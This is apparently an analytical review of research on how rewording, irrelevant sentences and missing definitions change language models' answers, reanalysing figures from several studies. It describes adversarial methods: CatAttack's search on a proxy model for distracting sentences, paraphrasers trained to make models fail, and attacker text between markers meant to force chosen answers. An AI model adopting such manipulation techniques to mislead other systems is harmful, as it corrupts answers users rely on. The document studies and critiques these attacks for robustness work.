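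| All wordings | Questions answered correctly in every wording | 20% |

None of these measures can show whether question 4 is hard or the model is confidently mistaken about it, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent.

### What changed in the 13 models

The real results followed the same pattern. Average accuracy was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of questions had conflicting outcomes. The table shows some of the TruthfulQA results.

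| Model | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Mismatch | At least one | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 13.7% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 17.2% | 51.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

Rewording affected GPT-4.1 much less than the small models. For 5.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it answered correctly in the original wording, the most common outcome among the rewordings was no longer correct, compared with 33.8% for Qwen-3 1.7B. On GSM8K, the rates were 1.9% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Qwen-3 1.7B. Even so, GPT-4.1 answered only 58.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording, almost 18 points below its normal score.

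The highest figures for conflicting outcomes are easy to misread because the factual benchmarks grade an answer as right, wrong or "not attempted". A model that gives a false answer to one wording and declines to answer another therefore also has conflicting outcomes. This accounts for nearly all of Qwen-3 1.7B's conflicts on SimpleQA, where it had conflicting outcomes on 47.2% of the questions but answered only 2.4% correctly in at least one wording.

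Some published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1's share of conflicting outcomes on TruthfulQA is given as 21.0%, but it should be at least 27.2%, because its last two columns above differ by 27.2 points and every question in that gap must have conflicting outcomes. The smaller figure may leave out the original wording. For GSM8K, the paper gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on all wordings as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another.

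### Faulty rewordings, noise and guesswork

GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the rewordings, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge, which raised agreement with people from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They conclude that the results hold, which is true for the weaker models. Llama-3 8B's mismatch rate, for example, fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-Mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, so faulty rewordings may have caused a third to a half of the apparent instability in these stronger models.

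If models had simply memorised the benchmarks, rewording should only hurt them. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also fail on the original and succeed on rewordings, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. On GSM8K, however, all 13 models had average accuracy 3.3 to 6.4 points below their accuracy on the original wording. The models may have seen the original wording before, or some of the rewordings may have been faulty.

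*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, helps to separate these causes. The team used stricter judges and tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. Among the models they compared by size, GSM8K scores dropped by only about two points.

The follow-up also tested whether rewording a question changes answers more than repeating it does. Four models answered seven wordings of each question five times each, this time with some randomness in the choice of tokens. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness varied more often between wordings than between repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated answers.

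Deterministic decoding was slightly random in practice because of how the software and hardware run the models. When the team reran GSM8K with identical settings, GPT-4.1-Mini's outcome changed on 1.0% of the original questions. That is close to the 1.4% mismatch remaining after the stricter filtering, so rewording may hardly matter for this model on school-level mathematics.

Faghih and colleagues take one right answer to any rewording of a question as evidence that a model has the knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it. GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one rewording of 44.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it had not answered correctly at first. They argue that a right answer is unlikely to be luck, since a model guessing a capital city at random would have thousands of cities to choose from.

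But a model may split its probability among a few plausible answers. If it has a 20% chance of being right on each of eight wordings, and the chances are independent, it has an 83% chance ($1-0.8^8$) of being right at least once. Such a model has low confidence in each answer, so its wrong answers may not be confident errors. Faghih and colleagues don't report confidence, so we can't tell how many of the changing answers were low-confidence ones.

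The follow-up treats the share of wordings that a model answers correctly as a property of each question. If that share is $A_q$ for question $q$, and a user tries $k$ random wordings, then

$$P(\text{at least one right}) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1-(1-A_q)^k\right],\qquad P(\text{all right})=\mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^k\right]$$

A model that answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none has an average accuracy of 50%. So does a model that answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. With five wordings of a question, the first model has a 50% chance of being right at least once and the same chance of being right every time. For the second model, those chances are 97% and 3%.

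Real models differ in the same way, though less starkly. GPT-5.4-Mini and the small Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average score on a benchmark of calls to software tools. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed, but 6.8 points behind when only one did. One success is enough only if somebody can check the answers, as with code that has tests. Someone who asks a factual question once and believes the reply doesn't benefit if a different wording would have worked.

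### Larger models and written reasoning

Faghih and colleagues used six sizes of Qwen-3 to study scale. Larger models were generally more consistent. Between the smallest and the largest, the mismatch rate fell from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA and from 17.7% to 4.1% on GSM8K. When the largest model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rates fell further, to 9.5% and 3.1%.

On SimpleQA, however, written reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes. The smallest model's rate rose from 9.1% to 28.4%. Its rate without reasoning was low mainly because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. With reasoning, it declined only 38% and answered most of the others incorrectly.

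The follow-up found a bigger exception on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Written reasoning lowered Qwen-3's accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. The largest model lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 points on the stricter measure. On GSM8K, the stricter measure rose by an average of 7.8 points. Reasoning can make a model more or less dependable, depending on the task, and the change in accuracy is a poor predictor of which will happen.

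### Is rigid scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies came from the scoring. A program that looks for one exact phrase will mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently in response to a new prompt. Other programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of checking its written answer, and those probabilities can shift when the option labels change from letters to numbers.

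The study tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model judged the written answers, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Using a judge made little difference on mathematics problems, where the original scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

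This is strong evidence against the largest reported swings in average scores, but it doesn't explain the changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the outcome was the same under all twelve, which they present as a sign of stability. The other 27% had conflicting outcomes even under human grading, and for the hardest science questions the figure was 48%. Their templates changed the instructions and answer format, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself, but both found that averages stayed steady while individual answers changed.

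Faghih and colleagues also tried to avoid rigid scoring. They treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer. For the factual questions, four models judged each answer, and a verdict counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models.

However, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that model judges themselves give inconsistent verdicts when researchers reword the judging instructions, and *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that this inconsistency exceeds the random variation between runs. Faghih and colleagues avoided that particular problem by keeping the instructions fixed.

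### Do newer models still change their answers?

The newest OpenAI model tested is GPT-4.1 in the four-benchmark study and GPT-5.4-Mini in the follow-up. Some tests of more recent models look reassuring, but they measure other things.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models gave answers with very similar meanings across five reformulations of 15 public questions about bird flu. The study measured how similar the answers were, and similar answers can still be wrong.

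*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or a watercolour painting, both left in the rain. The study reworded 262 of these prompts for four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by one to six points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. But each share is an average, like the 60% in the invented example. The margins of error were also wide, and for one model the true change could be anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

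Two of the newest models did vary with rewording in a creative task. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models describe. Across five rewordings of one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.80 and 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on three rewordings and GPT-6 Astra on two. With ten responses per wording, chance may explain some of the variation. The variation also doesn't show errors, because a description of an alien has no right answer.

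### When someone chooses the wording

An attacker can still exploit ordinary rewordings by trying several and keeping the one that works. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, automated this by training a small model to write paraphrases, rewarding it when another small model answered a paraphrase wrongly. A judge had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. They then tried five paraphrases of each TruthfulQA question that a model had originally answered correctly.

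| Model | At least one failure, ordinary rewordings | At least one failure, five trained paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 43% | 86% |

The first column follows from Faghih and colleagues' figures. The two studies graded answers differently and used different numbers of rewordings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that selection greatly increases the failure rate and that ordinary rewordings already cause many failures. GPT-5 was far more robust, failing on 6% to 10% of single trained paraphrases, depending on the benchmark. For 15% to 26% of questions, it failed on at least one of five paraphrases. Some of these may not be real failures, because the same judge approved paraphrases in training and in the test, and the paraphraser may have learned to get questions with changed meanings past it.

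When a court consults a language model, both sides have a reason to look for a favourable wording. The US federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, using nine forms of the question. They found that slight changes of form could reverse a model's conclusion about whether a policy covered the loss, and warned that interested parties could exploit this. However, not all nine forms are paraphrases. One asks whether the person is *not* covered, which reverses the correct yes-or-no reply, so a model may have handled the negation badly.

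### Remedies

If a model can answer a question correctly only in some wordings, it might do better by considering several at once. Faghih and colleagues tried this on a subset of SimpleQA. They instructed the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one answer, or say so if it didn't know. The last column below is the share of attempted answers that were correct, calculated from their figures.

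| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
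| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Correct answers rose for six of the seven models, which Faghih and colleagues call an improvement, but for five of those six, wrong answers rose much more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29. These five models mostly changed by answering questions they had previously declined, and they usually got them wrong. For a user who can't check the answers, this is worse than the original problem. Only GPT-4.1 gained correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, while GPT-4o declined more often.

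Another option is to rewrite the request before the model sees it. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a program to add technical terms and explicit instructions to prompts, such as changing "fix the code" to a request to debug it against syntax standards. This cut the variance of code-generation scores by 40.7%. However, some of the variants they tested included irrelevant background or deliberate ambiguity, so the result covers more than rewording. A program that adds requirements may also change what the user asked for.

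Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, adjust the model instead. They start from the observation that harmless changes to a prompt can push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. If $M_i(x)$ is one such value for input $x$, and $\delta x$ is a random change, the average shift is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta x}\left[M_i(x+\delta x)\right]-M_i(x)$$

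Their remedy, called debiasing, subtracts a correction $b_i$ from the value, so the model uses $M_i(x)-b_i$. It doesn't require the correct answers or full retraining.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero and "no" otherwise. It gives −1 to a question whose answer is "no" and +2 to one whose answer is "yes". Reformatting the prompts adds 1.5 to both scores, making them 0.5 and 3.5, so the first answer is now wrong. Subtracting 1.5 from every score corrects it. The original prompts would then score −2.5 and 0.5, so both answers would still be right, although the second score would be closer to zero.

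A fixed correction fails when the shifts differ too much. If reformatting moves the first score up to 0.5 and the second down to −0.5, both answers are wrong, and no single subtraction can fix them because the scores are in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues observed both kinds of case, as well as some in which changing the prompt helped. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on classification tasks where changes to the prompt's formatting, spelling and markup had lowered performance. They didn't test whether debiasing would help when a user rewords the question itself.

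## Irrelevant sentences that mislead reasoning models

People often include irrelevant details when they ask a model for help. Shi, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) that most benchmarks contained only relevant information. They built GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant details, and found that accuracy fell sharply. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also tested irrelevant clauses in word problems.

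A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it should be more likely to notice that a sentence is irrelevant. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* with an attack called CatAttack, named after one of the sentences they added to mathematics problems: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

### Searching on a cheaper model

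Rajeev and colleagues wanted to mislead DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but thousands of trials on it would have been slow and expensive. They therefore searched for misleading text using DeepSeek V3, a weaker, non-reasoning model from the same family. GPT-4o wrote text to add before or after a problem, V3 answered, and another model compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o used the earlier attempts to write something different, up to 20 times per problem. The method needs only V3's answers, not its gradients.

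| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Sampled at the start | 2,000 |
| V3 answered the original correctly | 1,618 |
| V3 failed with some added text | 574 |
| R1 also failed with that text | 114 |
| People judged the problem unchanged | About 68 |
| R1's answer was really wrong | About 55 |

The last two rows assume that the percentages from the human check apply to all 114 problems. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the problem and criticise its own drafts, but human checkers still found that 40% of the altered problems no longer matched the originals. R1's answer agreed with the checkers' own solution in about a fifth of the remaining problems.

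The search also gave V3 up to 20 chances to fail on each problem. Even if the added text had no effect, a model with a 2% chance of error on each attempt would fail at least once in 20 independent attempts 33% of the time ($1-0.98^{20}$), which is close to CatAttack's 35% success rate on V3. V3's real chance of error is unknown and surely varies between problems, but some of the 574 failures probably had little to do with the added text. R1 might also have failed on some of the 114 problems in their original form.

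### Three sentences for any problem

From these results, Rajeev and colleagues picked three additions that didn't depend on the problem: the fact about cats, some financial advice ("Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments") and a question ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?").

The financial advice is not always irrelevant. In one example, Kim spends 25,000 dollars to open a store, has expenses of 1,500 a month and takes ten months to recover the opening cost, so her monthly revenue must be 4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered 4,625. Kim would need that much if she saved 20% of her monthly profit and used the rest to recover the cost, since 2,500 ÷ 0.8 = 3,125, and 3,125 + 1,500 = 4,625. V3 may have read the advice as a condition of the problem, which is defensible.

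The question about 175 adds a false hint without changing the problem. Without the hint, R1 correctly found that a side of a triangle was 61 units long. When the hint followed the same problem, R1 made a mistake in the geometry, couldn't find a length that fitted, and settled on 175 because "the problem suggests" it.

In another example, the financial advice followed a calculus problem, and R1 failed to apply the requirement that an interval lie within the function's domain. Its printed solution contains nothing about savings. R1 might have made the same mistake on a second attempt at the original problem, so this example alone can't show that the advice caused the error.

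In a third example, the hint supposedly changed V3's answer for a man's weight from 171.43 pounds to 160. But 160 is the correct answer, so either the two numbers are in the wrong order or the hint helped.

### Errors that would have happened anyway

Rajeev and colleagues ran 225 problems several times with and without each sentence to separate the effect of the sentences from ordinary variation. They tested R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Each figure below is an error rate divided by that model's normal error rate.

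| Added text | R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Hint of 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Failure with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these results it did not change R1's error rate and raised the smaller model's by only about a quarter.

The bottom row is the paper's main result. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But a problem counts as a failure here if the model gets it wrong with any of the three sentences, so the model has three chances to fail instead of the one used for the normal rate. Three independent attempts at the original problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time for R1 ($1-0.985^3$) and 8.2% for the smaller model, which almost matches the reported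 rates.

The attempts are probably not independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. If R1 got the same 1.5% of problems wrong every time, allowing three attempts would add no errors. The fair baseline therefore lies between 1.5% and 4.4%. Rajeev and colleagues ran each original problem ten times to measure the normal error rate, so they could have calculated how often at least one of three attempts at an original problem fails.

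The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty. The hint doubled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 3.0%, which is from about 20 to 40 wrong answers in six runs of 225 problems. A few problems could account for most of the difference, and the paper gives no margins of error. It also doesn't compare these sentences with ordinary ones that nobody had selected for causing errors, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

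### Longer answers

The added sentences also seemed to make models write longer answers. The table shows how often the answer was more than 1.5, 2 or 4 times as long as the answer to the original problem.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

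Length needs a baseline as much as accuracy does, because a reasoning model's solutions to the same problem can vary widely in length between attempts. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often this variation occurred when they repeated the original problems. For the two OpenAI models, they report lengths but not error rates.

### Why a small error rate makes a large ratio

The paper describes R1's result as an increase of more than 300%. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%, and R1 still answers 95.5% of the problems correctly.

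A more recent experiment shows that a ratio can be misleading. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added irrelevant passages to graduate economics problems and tested 38 models.

| | Errors per 1,000 answers, original | Errors per 1,000, with added text | Ratio | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on mathematics, any of three sentences | 15 | 45 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 38 models on economics, one passage | 413 | 536 | 1.3 | 123 |

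CatAttack looks much stronger than the economics passages if we compare the ratio of errors with and without the added text, but the economics passages caused about four times as many extra errors. Models already made 413 errors on the economics questions without the added text, so their ratio couldn't exceed 2.4 even if they got every question wrong.

The released code for Collinear AI's *CatAttack* calls the ratio an "attack success rate", although that term normally means the share of inputs on which an attack works. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, some models became up to 700% more likely to err in tests on 1,000 GSM8K problems. A rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 4% would be a 700% increase.

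A small increase in errors can mislead in the other direction, by making a weak model look robust. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems with distractors, reports that Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points of accuracy on one benchmark, probably because it started at 26.4% and had little to lose. On another benchmark, Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Readers need the error rates with and without distractors to interpret either measure.

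### Red herrings in economics problems

Akimitsu's experiment is better designed than CatAttack to isolate the effect of the added text. Each of the 60 problems had two versions, one with and one without a red herring, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed for the solution. Every model answered each version five times, and Akimitsu averaged the results, so ordinary variation affected both versions equally.

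Red herrings lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse, and only Claude Sonnet 4 was essentially unchanged. The largest drop was 27.3 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the loss from the red herrings.

The models also tended to rate the altered problems as easier than the originals, although they got more of them wrong. This suggests that the models would make many of these errors without warning the user, though a difficulty rating isn't a confidence score.

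The main uncertainty is whether Akimitsu is right that the red herrings left the correct answers unchanged. The problems are available only on request, to keep them out of training data, so a reader can't easily look for cases like Kim's store. A second model agreed with 97.6% of the grades it checked, but this doesn't show whether the red herrings changed any correct answers.

Newer models can be robust to other changes in a prompt. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which rearranged the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways, GPT-5.4 lost an average of only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The benchmark didn't add distracting facts, so it didn't test whether these models would ignore them.

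### What could appear in a real message

Unlike "zoning tapping fiennes", most of this added text could appear in a real message. A student might well ask whether the answer is around 175, and a request about a business could easily include advice on saving money. The cat sentence is less likely, though people sometimes go off topic. Red herrings like Akimitsu's are the most realistic, since real documents contain many facts that a given question doesn't need.

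The readable sentences are also much weaker. The three nonsense words lowered a 2019 classifier's accuracy on positive reviews by 57 points, whereas the most effective single sentence in CatAttack lowered R1's accuracy by about 1.5 points. The nonsense string seems to exploit what one classifier learned about rare words. The hint and the red herrings probably exploit a more general tendency of models to treat the contents of a prompt as relevant. This is usually sensible, especially in textbook problems, but it leads to errors when a message contains something irrelevant. If this explanation is right, these errors resemble the errors on white dogs that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe, which come from a gap in the training data.

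Extra text can even help a model answer correctly. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". When the prompt also included a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, "Spanish" came first. Irrelevant or random text, by contrast, slightly lowered the correct answer's score in all but one of the models tested. A model that ignored everything outside the question would avoid this drop but would also lose the benefit of helpful context.

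### Remedies and reasoning time

Shi and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helps. Another remedy, self-consistency, samples several answers and takes the most common one. If a distracting sentence makes a model wrong on one attempt in five, a majority of five independent attempts will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Voting won't help if the sentence makes the model wrong every time. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models give varying answers, so voting may suit reasoning models better.

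Training models to resist irrelevant sentences has had mixed results. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial problems with strong distractors, and performance improved even on problems unlike those in training. A search that uses a second model to score each step of a solution improved it further. But Weights & Biases report that fine-tuning against CatAttack did not protect models from new sentences. Jia and Liang's retrained model similarly failed when they moved their added sentence.

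More reasoning time can help a great deal when a model is told which text to ignore. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini mathematics problems and told them to disregard everything between two markers. An attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. As the models spent longer reasoning, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. In some settings it rose first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

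This test is easier than CatAttack in one respect, because in CatAttack R1 had to work out for itself that a sentence was irrelevant. The attacks also counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

Reasoning has been a weaker defence without such markers. In *DAGGER*, reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points to distractors while using about five times as many tokens as standard models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic, 2026) reports that R1 has a "sweet spot" beyond which extra reasoning can lower its performance, partly because it keeps returning to approaches it has already tried. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where longer reasoning makes results worse. R1's wrong answer to the triangle problem took 16,420 tokens, seven times as many as its correct one.

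## Confident errors that rewording does not reveal

A test that rewords a question finds an error only when the model's answer changes, so an unchanged answer may still be wrong. A stable error is a wrong answer that stays the same under every rewording tried.

Suppose a contract defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in its Exhibit A, and a later clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model is given the clause but not the definition.

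| Wording | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must the distributor report a similar name that isn't in Exhibit A? | No | Yes |
| If a similar name isn't in Exhibit A, does the distributor have to report it? | No | Yes |
| Is the distributor obliged to report similar names outside Exhibit A? | No | Yes |

Nothing changes, so the test finds no error. Someone has to supply the correct answer, which a search for flips doesn't need.

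Paraphrase tests miss overstability for another reason. Overstability appears only when the correct answer changes and the model's answer doesn't, and paraphrasing keeps the correct answer the same. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the correct answers to well-known riddles by editing them slightly, so that the trick disappeared and the obvious answer became correct.

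| Question | Correct answer | An overstable model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How? | His horse is called Friday | His horse is called Friday |
| A cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. How? | Monday is three days after Friday | His horse is called Friday |

### When a definition is missing

The trademark example comes from Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026). They studied what happens when a document gives familiar words a special meaning and a model sees a passage without the definition.

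For their most controlled test, they made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, they decided whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a common word with its usual meaning. A language model then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from examples of the terms in use. The table shows error rates on the 456 questions that both models answered.

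| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented words | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common words with their usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| All questions | 28.5% | 18.2% |
| All questions, with a definition supplied | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Redefined words probably cause the most errors because a familiar word, unlike an invented one, doesn't show the reader that something is missing. The gap may be smaller than it appears in the table, though. When DeepSeek answered a larger set of 761 questions, its error rate on redefined words was 36%.

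To correct most of these errors, the definition has to come from the source. On the larger set, supplying the source's definitions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%. When DeepSeek wrote its own explanation of each term instead, accuracy rose only to 70.8%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones.

Wu and Xiao call an error stable if the model repeats it when asked the same question again, which is a weaker requirement than repeating it when the question is reworded. They sampled ten more answers to each question, with some randomness. Of DeepSeek's 229 errors, 93 were repeated identically in all ten answers, and a majority vote still left 142 wrong. They didn't reword the questions, so some of the 93 might change under another wording, but rewording a question can't supply a definition that the model has never seen.

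They then tested whether the model's behaviour gives any warning that an answer is wrong. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Warning sign | All questions | Redefined words | Invented words | Usual meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten answers | 0.616 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
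| Low stated confidence | 0.617 | 0.463 | 0.715 | 0.644 |

Neither sign was reliably better than chance on redefined words. Stated confidence worked best on invented words, where the model can detect that the term is unfamiliar.

Errors on questions about real contracts were harder to fix. Without definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong. Supplying the definitions fixed 163 of these errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the questions. Two other models checked 20 questions from each collection against the sources, and both supported the stored answer for 18 of the made-up questions but only 13 of the contract questions.

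These answers count as errors even though they fit the passage and a person who read only the reporting clause might also say yes. A user who asks about a contract wants to know what the contract requires, and the answers get that wrong. Many systems give the model only a few retrieved passages, and in Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

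### Repeated answers and second opinions

Stable errors also occur when no definition is missing. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original wrong one. In the two model families they compared (3 to 72 billion parameters and 1 to 70 billion), larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. They made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, so these errors made up a larger share of the total.

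Many error detectors treat an answer as probably right if the model keeps giving it. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on variation in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. This drop was almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues had selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. A small classifier trained on the model's internal values gave a more informative result, with its AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.79.

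Different models seldom shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added the internal values of a second model that had read the same answer, which raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87.

Wu and Xiao found far more overlap. DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% of the made-up questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong incorrect, compared with about 29% if the two models' errors were independent. The overlap is higher partly because Wu and Xiao counted any error on the same question. The cause of the errors probably matters too, since a second model may have learned a fact that the first got wrong, but it can't have learned a definition that neither was shown.

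Confidence seems to work better as a warning about answers that change with the wording. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about medical images, uncertainty predicted with an AUROC of 0.82 which answers would flip when the question was reworded. The tasks are too different to compare this figure directly with 0.62. Still, if the pattern is general, checking confidence and rewording the question will tend to catch the same errors and miss the same ones.

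### Errors that some wording corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose sorting errors by whether any rewording produces the correct answer. They take a question that a model got wrong, paraphrase it without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the amount of randomness. They then give the question one of three labels.

| Label | What happens across all the versions | Share of errors | Share if some prompts invite "I don't know" |
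|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one answer is correct | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | No answer is correct and none expresses uncertainty | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No answer is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say two, although they know it was Noah's ark.

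The shares are for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, with ten paraphrases. Confabulations fall from 36% to 4%, but one "I don't know" among all the versions is enough to move a question into the bottom row, so a user who asks in the original wording may still get a confident wrong answer with no warning.

A confabulation isn't necessarily a stable error either. A model that names a different wrong city each time has confabulated, and a paraphrase test would detect the disagreement. The test would miss confabulations in which the wrong answer stays the same, and Kim and colleagues don't report how many there are.

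Rewording can correct a semantic illusion, but often only a few wordings work. For the median question with this label, Gemma was right in 17% of 30 wordings and Llama in 13%, so rewording such a question once will usually produce another wrong answer. Some of the right answers may also be lucky guesses, as with the models that split their probability among several plausible answers.

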